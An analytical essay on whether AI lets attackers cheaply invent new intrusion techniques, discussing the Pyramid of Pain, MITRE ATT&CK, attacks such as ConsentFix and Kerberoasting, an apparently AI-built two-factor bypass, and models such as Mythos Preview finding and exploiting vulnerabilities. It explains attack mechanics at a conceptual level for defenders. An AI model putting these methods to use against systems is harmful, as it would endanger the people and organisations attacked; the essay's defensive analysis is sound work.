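# Can AI attackers cheaply invent new tactics and techniques, not just new tools?

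## Why attacker behaviour has been the costly thing to change

Defenders of computer networks find intruders by the traces they leave. Some traces are objects, such as a malicious file or a server's internet address, which security teams call indicators. Others are patterns of behaviour, such as copying stored passwords out of a computer's memory or gathering stolen files in one place before sending them out. For more than a decade, the standard advice to defenders has been to concentrate on behaviour, a practice known as behavioural detection, because an attacker can swap a file or an address within hours or days but needs much longer to find and learn a new way of working. AI puts that reasoning in doubt. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, join familiar steps into a new attack chain (a sequence in which each step gives the access that the next one needs) and try another route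 after a defence has blocked it, attackers might be able to change their behaviour almost as quickly and easily as they replace a file.

AI has made only some changes in attacker behaviour easy. It lets attackers vary the details of a known method with little effort, and it helps them learn methods that other people invented. Wholly new methods remain rare in reports of real attacks, though investigators often cannot tell whether AI was involved in an attack. A new method does not escape detection just by being new, because it still has to act on operating systems and login services that defenders can watch. Behavioural detection therefore keeps much of its value if defenders respond far faster than they used to.

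### The Pyramid of Pain

In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security researcher David Bianco ranked the traces of an attack by how much trouble it causes the attacker when defenders learn to recognise and block them. The labels in the last column below come from the version of his diagram in Splunk's *Bluenomicon*, a collection of essays by network defenders that includes a chapter by Bianco.

| Level, from the bottom | Example | What the attacker must do after a block | Label |
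|---|---|---|---|
| Hash values | The digital fingerprint of one malicious file | Change a single bit of the file, which gives it a new fingerprint | Trivial |
| IP addresses | The address of a server that the attacker controls | Move to another server or go through a proxy | Easy |
| Domain names | A registered name such as "evil.net" | Register and host a new name, then wait up to a day or two for it to spread | Simple |
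| Network and host artefacts | An odd identification string that a scanning tool sends to websites | Work out what gave the tool away and reconfigure it | Annoying |
| Tools | A password cracker that the attacker brings along | Find or write a replacement and become proficient with it | Challenging |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) | Pass-the-Hash: logging in with a stolen password hash in place of the password | Learn a new way of working | Tough |

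*Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) gives a rough estimate that attackers need under an hour to get round a blocked file hash, a day or two to get round a blocked address, and possibly months to redesign an operation that defenders recognise by its behaviour. If these figures are even roughly right, a change at the top of the ranking takes something like a thousand times as long as a change at the bottom.

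Bianco published the post on 1 March 2013, eleven days after the security company Mandiant released a report on an espionage group called APT1. The report's appendices listed many of the group's domain names and described in great detail how more than 40 of its tools behaved. Most of the discussion Bianco saw was about the domain names, which the group could easily replace.

The idea predates the post. In the *Bluenomicon* chapter, Bianco recalls a meeting at a multinational company whose intelligence team had just logged its millionth indicator. The managers wanted to know when all million would go into the detection systems. Bianco, who led detection there, thought the great majority were not worth the trouble. He couldn't persuade anyone by talking, so he drew the pyramid that evening in a hotel lobby. It ranks indicators by how hard it is for an attacker to replace them once defenders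 know about them.

The chapter also describes a real case in which defenders moved up the levels one at a time. From 2009 Bianco's team faced a state-sponsored group, called APTX in the chapter. The team began by blocking server addresses and missed a good deal of the group's activity. It then spotted a pattern in the web addresses that the group's malware contacted. The group changed the pattern and then switched to encrypted connections, and after each change the team's detection was poor for a time. The group later moved to a different protocol. Eventually the team noticed a regular "heartbeat" message in the core of the malware, which stayed the same whatever protocol carried it.

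Last, they learned how the group worked. It collected stolen files in one place, packed them into encrypted archives of exactly 650 million bytes, and moved those across the network before sending them out. A rule that detected encrypted archives in transit let the team interrupt a theft early one morning. The group spent some time trying to find out what had exposed it, then shut down its connections. All its later attempts to get back in failed.

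This is one defender's recollection of one group, and the rule at the top was narrower than the theory suggests, because it detected a habit of packing files. A group determined to stay could have changed that habit without inventing a new way to steal data. Perhaps APTX left because it never worked out which habit had led to its detection. So some behaviours at the top level of the pyramid are much harder to change than others.

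### Tactic, technique and procedure

The usual terms for telling those things apart come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE started it in 2013 so that its staff could imitate real intruders inside a monitored Windows network and check whether the sensors detected them. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes the catalogue's design.

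MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain the terms through the theft of login details:

- The tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, here to obtain credentials.
- The technique is the general way of reaching that goal. One technique is "dumping" credentials, which means copying them out of the operating system that stores them. A sub-technique narrows this down, for instance to copying them from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins.
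- The procedure is what a particular attacker did in a particular case. Strom and colleagues give the example of a group known as APT28 using PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, to get inside that process and read its memory.

An attacker who rewrites the script that dumps credentials from the login process's memory has changed the procedure. An attacker who guesses passwords instead has changed the technique, and a defender who watches only that memory will miss the guessing. Changing the tactic would mean no longer needing credentials at all.

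Strom and colleagues expect tactics to stay nearly fixed because attackers' goals do. Some changes to MITRE's list of tactics have only reorganised it. MITRE once separated collecting data from removing it, and its *Updates* (2026) for April record the split of "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". The addition of "Impact" in 2019 was more substantial, but MITRE made it after attackers' goals had changed, when ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had made sabotage a common goal alongside theft. In practice, then, the AI inventions to look for are new techniques.

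The first public version of the catalogue, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The section on company networks and cloud services now has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, and that release added techniques in which attackers use AI or target it. These totals are a poor measure of invention because over the same years MITRE extended its coverage from Windows to macOS, Linux and the cloud, and in 2020 it reorganised the entries to introduce sub-techniques. Most entries also rest on public reports of attacks, so the catalogue may lack methods that nobody has detected.

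That limits what studies built on the catalogue can show. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mapped 13,873 actions by accounts that had misused AI onto ATT&CK and found 482 different techniques across all 14 tactics in the version current at the time. The count is good evidence that attackers use AI at every stage of an intrusion, but weak evidence about novelty, because sorting actions into existing categories is a poor way to find one that doesn't have a category yet.

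### What a new technique costs

*TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019) explains why techniques change slowly. Once inside a network, an attacker must use technology somebody else designed, and a system such as Windows offers a limited number of ways to steal a password or start a program on another machine. Attackers of all kinds therefore share a relatively small set of workable techniques. Anyone who wants to avoid the known ones must "expend vast resources" on developing others, and those resources fall into five categories.

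The first is discovery. Someone must notice that a system permits something its designers or defenders did not foresee. This may mean finding a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker do what the system should forbid. A vulnerability unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day. Some methods need no flaw. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* describes device code phishing, in which attackers misuse a legitimate sign-in process meant for televisions and printers.

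The next step is building. An attacker can't use a vulnerability without an exploit, which is the code or input that turns it into an effect, and misusing a feature generally takes some tooling.

The method then needs testing, since victims run different software versions with different settings and different security products. Bianco, in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, doubts that testing is still much of a burden for attackers with AI, because when another attempt costs almost nothing, they can succeed with a system that fails 95% of the time. That is plausible for criminals who attack many targets and do not mind being detected. But a spy who hopes to stay hidden for months risks detection with every failed attempt.

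The fourth obstacle is training. Operators have to learn what a new method does, when it fails and what to do next. Bianco noted in 2013 that even a change of tool requires training.

Finally, the first time attackers use a method, they risk exposing it to defenders, who can describe it to one another. Bianco argues in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* that once defenders share what they know about a technique or tool, the attacker cannot recover the investment.

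An attacker pays for discovery, building, testing and training mostly once, and can spread that cost over every victim until defenders learn to recognise the method. Six months of work is worthwhile if the method succeeds against two hundred companies, but not if defenders recognise it after the second. In a follow-up post, *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013), Bianco granted that defenders must also spend money before they can detect behaviour, but argued that each further detection then adds only a little cost, while the attacker pays the full cost of relearning every time. Cheap invention would reduce the cost of developing a new method. It would also reduce the attacker's loss when a method becomes known, because the attacker could soon produce another.

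### The argument under test

The case against behavioural detection runs as follows.

1. Behaviour is costly to change because people must invent the new way of working and learn it.
2. AI can do the inventing and the learning cheaply.
3. The new behaviour escapes detection that defenders built for the old.
4. So aiming defence at behaviour loses its advantage.

Both sides accept premise 1 as an account of the past. Premise 2 combines a claim about learning techniques with a claim about inventing them, and an attacker can learn a technique without inventing it. Learning seems to have become faster. Push Security's *How AI broke the Pyramid of Pain* reports that four state-backed groups took up ClickFix, a trick in which a fake "prove you are human" page gets the visitor to run a malicious command, within one quarter. ConsentFix, a related trick that captures a login authorisation, went from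 the group APT29 to a criminal toolkit in six weeks. Push sells protection against such attacks, and fast copying does not by itself show that AI caused it. Most of the attackers in both cases were using someone else's idea.

Several researchers largely accept premise 2. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes agents that vary their methods and adjust to security measures, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that delegating attacks to AI removes the human bottleneck on launching more of them. The essay *Two Dudes and a GPU* argues that operators can now rent skills they once had to learn.

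Analysts of real intrusions mostly dispute premise 2's claim about invention. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, sees attackers applying AI to TTPs they already use, though it expects that to change as adoption grows. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) likewise argues that AI amplifies known attacker behaviour in industrial systems but creates no new category of attack. Their evidence is incomplete because, as Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) points out, AI assistance often leaves no mark in the records that investigators examine.

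Specialists in detection rules dispute premise 3. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) recommends basing rules on events that a technique causes however an attacker carries it out, so that a new procedure for the same technique still triggers the rule. Such a rule may not detect a different technique.

Others dispute premise 4. The pyramid is a ranking, so behaviour could become much easier to change and still be the hardest thing for an attacker to replace, particularly if AI has made files, addresses and domain names easier still. Virtualization Review takes roughly this position. Bianco also holds that the pyramid remains valid and that AI is generally not producing new styles of attack, but concedes that an AI-run intrusion can finish in minutes, before a human analyst has read the first alert. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) assumes that AI has lowered the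 cost of adaptive intrusion, and looks for a way to raise it again with decoy systems that use up the attacker's effort.

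## What counts as a new technique

Whether AI can invent new techniques depends partly on what people mean by "new". A security company may announce a new attack because the malicious file is new, because the attacker exploited an unreported flaw, or because the way of getting in is unfamiliar. A defender can deal with a new file in minutes, but dealing with an unfamiliar way of getting in may require records that the defender does not collect.

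### Six kinds of novelty

The table starts with changes to a single program and ends with changes to the attacker's goal.

| What is new | What it means | What a defender has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool variant | The attacker's program has different code but does the same things | Update signatures that match the old file; rules about behaviour should still work |
| Vulnerability | The attacker exploits a previously unknown flaw in a familiar way | Patch or isolate the affected software, and check whether anyone has already exploited it |
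| Procedure | The attacker carries out a known technique differently | Test whether existing rules still detect it, and widen any that depend on the old details |
| Chain | The attacker combines known steps in a way that nobody has used before | Connect alerts that look minor on their own, and block a step that the later ones depend on |
| Technique | The attacker reaches a familiar goal by a different general method | Usually collect other records, write a new rule and find a new countermeasure |
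| Tactic | The attacker pursues a goal that attackers did not pursue before | Reconsider what needs protecting, then what to detect |

AI already produces tool variants in real attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that intruders linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain harmless filler code, written by a language model, that disguises their purpose. LONGSTREAM's filler includes 32 pieces of code that check whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Such filler may fool a scanner that compares files, but LONGSTREAM downloads other software, and a defender can still watch for the download.

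A new procedure can evade a rule that appears to cover the whole technique. MITRE gives the example of an intruder who wants to know how a computer connects to its network. Windows has a small program that displays this, and a defender could record every use of it. But the intruder can get the same details through PowerShell, which that record would miss. A defender with one rule for each technique may therefore have large gaps. *Blog Posts* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre at MITRE, introduce a measure called "implementation coverage" to show gaps that a simple chart of covered techniques hides.

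Chains of techniques pose a different problem, because each step may look innocent. People log in with valid accounts all day, and MITRE notes that a login by itself would rarely justify an alert. An intruder might log in with a stolen password, open the company's own remote management software and copy files to a cloud service that the staff also use. A defender may have a record of every step and still miss the intrusion, because only the combination is suspicious. The chain would not appear as something new in MITRE's catalogue either, because MITRE puts tactics in no fixed order and familiar steps in a new sequence do not need a new entry.

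To decide whether a newly reported behaviour is a new technique, MITRE's staff compare it with existing entries. They consider what it achieves, how the attacker performs it, what the attacker needs beforehand, and whether defenders would have to detect or prevent it differently. If neither how it works nor how defenders counter it is conceptually different, it probably belongs in an existing entry.

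Those last questions are useful, but they can make the case against behavioural detection circular. If a technique counted as new only when it needed new detection, every new technique would escape existing rules by definition, and nobody could test whether novelty helps attackers hide. It is better to judge novelty by what the attacker does and needs, and then test separately whether existing rules catch the technique.

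Tactics are defined by the attacker's purpose, so the same action can belong to two of them. An intruder might delete files to hide evidence or to cripple a company, and MITRE calls the second tactic Impact. A company that has prepared only for theft might monitor data leaving its network. To prepare for sabotage, it also needs backups it can restore and a way to detect disk wiping.

### New to the attacker or new to the world

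All six kinds can be new to one attacker but already known to others. Google's researchers saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly listed vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude that contains lessons from more than 85,000 vulnerabilities reported to a Chinese platform between 2010 and 2016. Someone using it might learn to find a kind of flaw that was new to them but had been documented years earlier.

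An attacker who learns a published technique in an afternoon has avoided much of the effort that changing techniques takes, according to the Pyramid of Pain. But defenders could read about it too, and somebody has probably written a rule to detect it. If the technique is new to the world, no published rule for it exists, and a defender has to hope that a rule written for something else will catch it. Similarly, when an AI agent hijacks a management tool on a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attack and defence), the technique may be new to the agent, but human intruders have long turned administrators' tools against them.

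It is hard to prove that a technique is new to the world, so in practice the label can only mean that nobody has found an earlier description. MITRE acknowledges that victims and investigators never publish the vast majority of the incidents they discover, so a spy agency may have used a "new" technique secretly for years. MITRE's catalogue also includes methods that researchers have published but that no attacker is known to have used.

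### The two-factor bypass of May 2026

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Several prominent criminals were planning to use it against many victims at once. The exploit let them skip two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

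Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, though it does not think the model was its own Gemini. Much of the evidence comes from the style of the exploit, a Python script full of tutorial-style explanatory notes. The script also has detailed help menus, a textbook layout, and a vulnerability severity score that the model apparently made up.

This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for help with the code. Google's argument about who found the flaw depends more on its type. The tool's developer had hard-coded an assumption about whom or what to trust, which contradicted the rule that users must pass the second check. Automated testing tools mostly look for crashes or for places where dangerous input can reach sensitive code. They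 tend to miss flaws in a program that runs exactly as written but rests on a bad assumption. A language model can read the code, infer what the developer meant to enforce and notice the exception. That makes AI discovery plausible, but human reviewers find such mistakes too.

The vulnerability was new, whoever found it, but attackers would have exploited it using established techniques. The exploit works only for someone with a valid username and password, so the criminals would first have had to steal, guess or buy those. They would then have logged in and exploited a flaw in a web-accessible program. Logging in with valid accounts and exploiting public-facing applications both have long-standing entries in MITRE's catalogue. MITRE describes the latter as a general technique that depends on vulnerable software. It deliberately leaves individual exploits out of its list of techniques because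 there are too many and defenders deal with most of them in the same way, by scanning for vulnerable software and patching it quickly.

An organisation using the tool would therefore have needed an update, and perhaps a temporary block on outside access, but not a new theory of how intruders behave. Once inside, the criminals would still have had to create accounts, run programs or copy data, and rules that detect those actions would have been as useful as before.

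The case is still serious, because mass exploitation of an unknown flaw in popular software can do far more damage than a brilliant technique that one spy uses twice. The bypass is evidence that AI can make new vulnerabilities cheaper to find and exploit. It would have been evidence of a new technique if the model had discovered, for example, a general weakness in how two-factor authentication works across many products that no single patch could remove.

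### Kerberoasting

People have devised techniques of that more general kind, such as Kerberoasting. It is named after Kerberos, the system that lets people on a Windows company network log in once and then use many services. A central server gives each user "tickets" to show to the services. Part of each ticket is encrypted with a key that comes from the password of the account running the service. Any ordinary user can request these tickets, so an attacker who controls one ordinary account can collect them and guess passwords on another computer until one unlocks a ticket. The attacker then has the password of a service account, which may have far more access than the original account.

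Kerberoasting combined familiar parts. The Kerberos tickets worked as designed, and attackers had been guessing passwords for decades. It could therefore be classed as only a new chain of known steps, or as a new procedure for password guessing.

Kerberoasting has a strong claim to be a new technique by MITRE's tests. The attacker needs only an ordinary account or, according to MITRE's *Steal or Forge Kerberos Tickets* (2020), a way to read network traffic. The attacker guesses passwords on their own computer, so a rule that counts failed logins won't detect it. The attacker also doesn't have to read the memory of the process that handles logins. Defenders have to look for unusual ticket requests instead, and they can make the guessing hopeless by giving service accounts long random passwords. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists a rule in Microsoft's Azure Sentinel monitoring service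 that looks for possible Kerberoasting.

But someone who uses broader categories could still call Kerberoasting password guessing. MITRE calls its last stage offline "brute force", meaning systematic guessing, and lists Kerberoasting as a sub-technique of stealing or forging Kerberos tickets. Forging a ticket is different from cracking a password, yet both fall under that parent technique. MITRE records that attackers forged a ticket during destructive attacks in Poland in 2025.

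The dates are misleading as well. MITRE's description cites a November 2014 presentation for SANS, a security training organisation. The current entry and its parent were both created on 11 February 2020, because MITRE introduced sub-techniques that year. Dating the invention by the entry would therefore place it more than five years too late. By 2020 the method was a standard feature of attack toolkits. The criminal group FIN7 is among its recorded users, but a published method that a group picks up from a toolkit is at most new to that group.

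### ClickFix and ConsentFix

ClickFix uses a fake "prove you are human" page to get the victim to paste in a command and run it. At the broadest level, this is the old trick of getting somebody to run something harmful. But because the victim enters the command by hand, there may be no suspicious attachment for an email filter to scan. A defender can still look for what the command does on the computer.

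ConsentFix removes that opportunity. *ConsentFix* (Jennings, 2025) describes how Push Security discovered the attack in use against several of its customers. Victims reached a legitimate but compromised website through a Google search, where a fake security check asked for their work email address. Only people at chosen organisations saw the next page, which told them to click a button that opened Microsoft's real login page. After they logged in, or picked an account they were already using, their browser went to an address containing a one-time authorisation code. The page with the button then asked them to copy that address and paste it in. With the code, the attacker could connect to the victim's account through Azure CLI, Microsoft's command-line tool for managing its cloud services.

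ConsentFix gets around two-factor authentication by misusing the normal way of connecting an app to an account, so the attacker never learns a password or has to pass a second check. The criminals' exploit in May 2026 also got around two-factor authentication, but it relied on a coding error in one product.

Jennings thought this attack was different enough from the usual phishing kits to deserve a new name, but pointed out how much it borrows. The copying and pasting come from ClickFix, and tricking people into connecting an app to their account comes from an older method, consent phishing. *ConsentFix (a.k.a. AuthCodeFix)*, by another security company, NVISO, calls it "the latest variant of the fix-type phishing attacks". The two companies agree on how the attack works and differ only in how they classify it.

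ConsentFix looks like a new technique compared with ClickFix, despite the similar name. The victim hands over an authorisation code instead of running a command, and everything happens inside the browser, which the security software on most computers barely monitors. Email filters don't help when the victim arrives from a search engine, and passkeys, a strong replacement for passwords, don't help because the victim logs in to the real Microsoft site. ConsentFix is less clearly new compared with consent phishing. The attacker still tricks someone into authorising an app, but uses one that Microsoft trusts by default and so avoids the restrictions that companies place on outside apps. On balance, it is reasonable to call ConsentFix a new technique built from known parts, though calling it a new form of consent phishing would not be wrong.

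ConsentFix left traces in Microsoft's logs, which record logins to Azure CLI. Few people other than administrators and developers have a reason to use Azure CLI, so Jennings recommends treating logins by anyone else as suspicious and checking whether later activity on the account comes from unfamiliar addresses. A company that already did both might have detected ConsentFix before it had a name. Push reports that its browser software blocked the attack before customers interacted with it, but this is a vendor's account of its own product.

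Later versions of the attack added smaller kinds of novelty to the same technique. Virtualization Review describes one in which the victim drags the address onto the page instead of pasting it. That is a new procedure, and it would defeat a rule that detects pasting but not one that detects the login. Researchers soon found other Microsoft apps that attackers could misuse in the same way, so a rule that covers only Azure CLI is too narrow. A toolkit then automated the work. According to VPNCentral's *ConsentFix v3 Toolkit Automates OAuth Attacks Against Microsoft Azure Accounts*, it keeps the same core idea, so it is a new tool for an existing technique. A newsletter could fairly report each of these as a new attack, but only the original required defenders to watch for a new method.

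### How finely the catalogue divides behaviour

Techniques have no natural unit. When someone reports an unfamiliar behaviour, MITRE can give it a new entry, make it a sub-technique or widen an existing entry to include it. MITRE says the choice "is not always clear", and its staff ask, among other things, whether defenders would think of the behaviour as separate. This is a sensible way to organise a reference work for defenders, but it means that the number of "new techniques" partly reflects editorial judgement.

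Reclassification can make the totals misleading. Tripwire's *MITRE ATT&CK July 2020 Update* (2020) puts the number of techniques for company networks at 266 before MITRE introduced sub-techniques. The current figure, six years later, is 227. The number fell because MITRE turned many narrow techniques into sub-techniques, so the drop doesn't mean attackers have fewer methods.

MITRE made a similar change in April 2026, when it split "Defense Evasion" by intent into "Stealth", which covers hiding and appearing to behave normally, and "Defense Impairment", which covers breaking the security systems themselves. This raised the number of tactics from 14 to 15. MITRE added no tactics in October, so the only recent addition came from splitting an old category. Anthropic's researchers used the earlier 14 tactics in their study of 832 banned accounts, but they could sort the same actions into 15 today.

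Many of the techniques added with the split are just as old. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) was created on 14 April 2026, but its first example is the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists the same entry under "added techniques", with a source from 2009. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software, explains that MITRE made the entry by merging three earlier ones, and tells customers to relabel their rules. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that no attacker changed behaviour when v19 was released.

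The relabelling could still make it look as if attackers had changed their behaviour. "Stealth" kept the identification number of "Defense Evasion", and Elastic warns that alerts from before and after the change can carry the same number with different meanings. A chart that isn't adjusted for this might show a sudden but false drop in attackers switching off security software in the spring of 2026.

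A program that only compared each version of the catalogue with the one before would also count two changes in other parts of it as new behaviour. In April, MITRE withdrew nine entries from the section on industrial control systems and put the same behaviours under broader headings. "Default Credentials", for instance, became a sub-technique of "Insecure Credentials". In October, MITRE restored a technique for delivering malicious apps to phones, which had last appeared in the catalogue nine versions earlier.

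Some additions do describe recent activity, including attackers' use of AI. The changelog has an entry for querying public AI services, for example to find out who works at a target and what technology it uses. Attackers previously did this research with search engines, so the entry shows that they have a new tool for it, but not that AI invented a way to break into anything.

The number of techniques in the catalogue can also stay the same when attackers invent a method, because MITRE may widen an existing entry to include it. In a talk listed on MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* page, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years while the names of the threats keep changing. He is probably right about most attacks. But a count of techniques would also look stable if attackers were finding many new procedures within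 each one, and a defender whose rules depend on the old procedures would miss the new ones.

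## Finding unknown vulnerabilities with AI

AI has most clearly made discovery cheaper for individual vulnerabilities, which MITRE leaves out of its catalogue of tactics and techniques. In 2024 the best language models could exploit vulnerabilities described to them, and by 2026 they were finding thousands that nobody had reported. Whether this lets attackers change their behaviour cheaply depends on how much of an intrusion changes when they use a new vulnerability.

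### How the search works

Programmers have long used automated tools to look for flaws. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and detects crashes. A static analysis tool examines the code without running it and flags patterns that are often dangerous. Neither kind of tool requires information about the program's purpose.

Searching with a language model is closer to what a human reviewer does. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated system with a scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and act repeatedly), and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads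 the code, proposes a place where it might fail, and runs the program to check. If the failure doesn't happen, the model revises or drops the idea. Otherwise it writes a report with an input that reproduces the problem.

The team points each run at a different file so that hundreds of runs don't find the same flaw. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain something interesting, and the search starts with files rated 5, such as those that process data from the internet. At the end, another run reads each report and filters out flaws that are real but trivial.

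Google Project Zero (2024) published extracts from one such search. Its agent, Big Sleep, looked for flaws in SQLite, a widely used database engine, starting with a recent code change because similar mistakes often occur near each other. The agent flagged that the new code may mishandle certain search conditions. Its first test failed because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked, so the agent rewrote the test to use a built-in feature instead. The program eventually crashed, but from a slightly different bug than the one the agent was looking for. A field that normally held column numbers could also hold -1 as a special marker, and one function treated the marker as an ordinary number.

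Google's researchers then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding the same flaw. They said this fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries, and thought one built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

A flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed for years, is better evidence that the two methods find different things. FFmpeg divides each picture into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Real videos have only a handful of slices, but an attacker could build one with enough slices that a real slice gets that number. According to the launch page of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The line fails only when a counter reaches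 one particular value, which random input will almost never produce. A reader who notices that the counter has no upper limit can go straight to that value. Mythos Preview found the 16-year-old flaw, although Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

Fuzzers have even more trouble with logic flaws, such as the one behind the two-factor bypass of May 2026, because these flaws don't crash the program. Mythos Preview found several of them, including some that let people log in without a password or two-factor code. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that first writes down what a project needs to protect, then checks each code change against that description.

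Logic flaws are also harder to confirm than memory errors. Software can detect a memory error almost perfectly, so it is easy to tell whether a model's report of one is right. But someone who knows the program may have to judge whether an unexpected login is a flaw or a feature.

### From described flaws to unreported ones

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could attack real software. They collected 15 known vulnerabilities, many of them in web software, and gave GPT-4 a browser, a terminal and web search through a scaffold of only 91 lines of code. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts when it had the public description of each vulnerability, and one (7%) when it did not. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

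These results suggested that AI would mainly help attackers exploit flaws that other people had found. But finding flaws was only part of GPT-4's difficulty. Without a description, it identified the right flaw in a third of cases, then usually failed to exploit it. The sample was also so small that one more success would have raised either percentage by nearly seven points.

A few months later, Big Sleep found a vulnerability in SQLite. Google Project Zero believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it had reached an official release.

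In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that in 8 of 100 runs o3 found a flaw Heelan already knew about, and that it also found one nobody had reported. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the known flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. A model that usually misses a flaw can still find it if someone pays for enough runs.

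That July, Google announced that Big Sleep had found an SQLite flaw that attackers already knew about and were about to use. Google Cloud credits both the agent and clues from Google's threat researchers for the discovery, so the search was narrower than checking the whole program for any flaw.

The largest public test of the period was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025 with systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper named after the winning team's system, contrasts the contest with one DARPA finished in 2016. The earlier systems used techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution, which calculates what input would send a program down a given path. They worked on simplified programs, while the 2025 systems worked on real open-source software.

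According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. Together, the teams found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43, and they also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the programme's manager on how the teams combined language models with older kinds of analysis, so the result doesn't show what a model could do alone.

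### Mythos Preview and later models

Mythos Preview was a bigger advance in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already find serious flaws in most of the software the company's researchers tried, but it turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test. The test left out the sandbox that normally stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

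Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview found unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. It let anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine that shared files through a common service called NFS. The model found the flaw and wrote the exploit in several hours, with no help after the initial request. In several thousand scans of Linux, it also found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but Linux's layers of protection stopped it from exploiting any of them.

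At first, outsiders could not verify much of this because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not publish the details. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos preview* notes that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute and other experts asked for the rate of false reports. Some confirmation has since come from software maintainers. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

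Attackers can also exploit N-days, which are vulnerabilities that are publicly known but not yet patched on every system. The patch itself helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what the maker fixed. This used to take experts days or weeks, and users had that long to install the update.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that time remains. In June, the researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, with three attempts at each. It triggered 14 of the flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes, and built working exploits for 8 in about 12 hours. Firefox users received the fixes a median of 19 days after they became public. The tests used the engine on its own, so an attacker would still have had to escape the rest of the browser.

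Mythos Preview triggered 18 of 21 Windows kernel flaws within six hours and built 8 exploits that raised an ordinary user to the highest level of control, although Microsoft doesn't publish Windows source code, which should have made the task harder. No other model in the test produced a complete Windows exploit. Even with Microsoft's automatic update service for companies, which Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's devices.

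Anthropic had expected its lead to last six to eighteen months. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) questioned that estimate in early May, after the release of GPT-5.5. More capable models followed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14% to 17% at each of those levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

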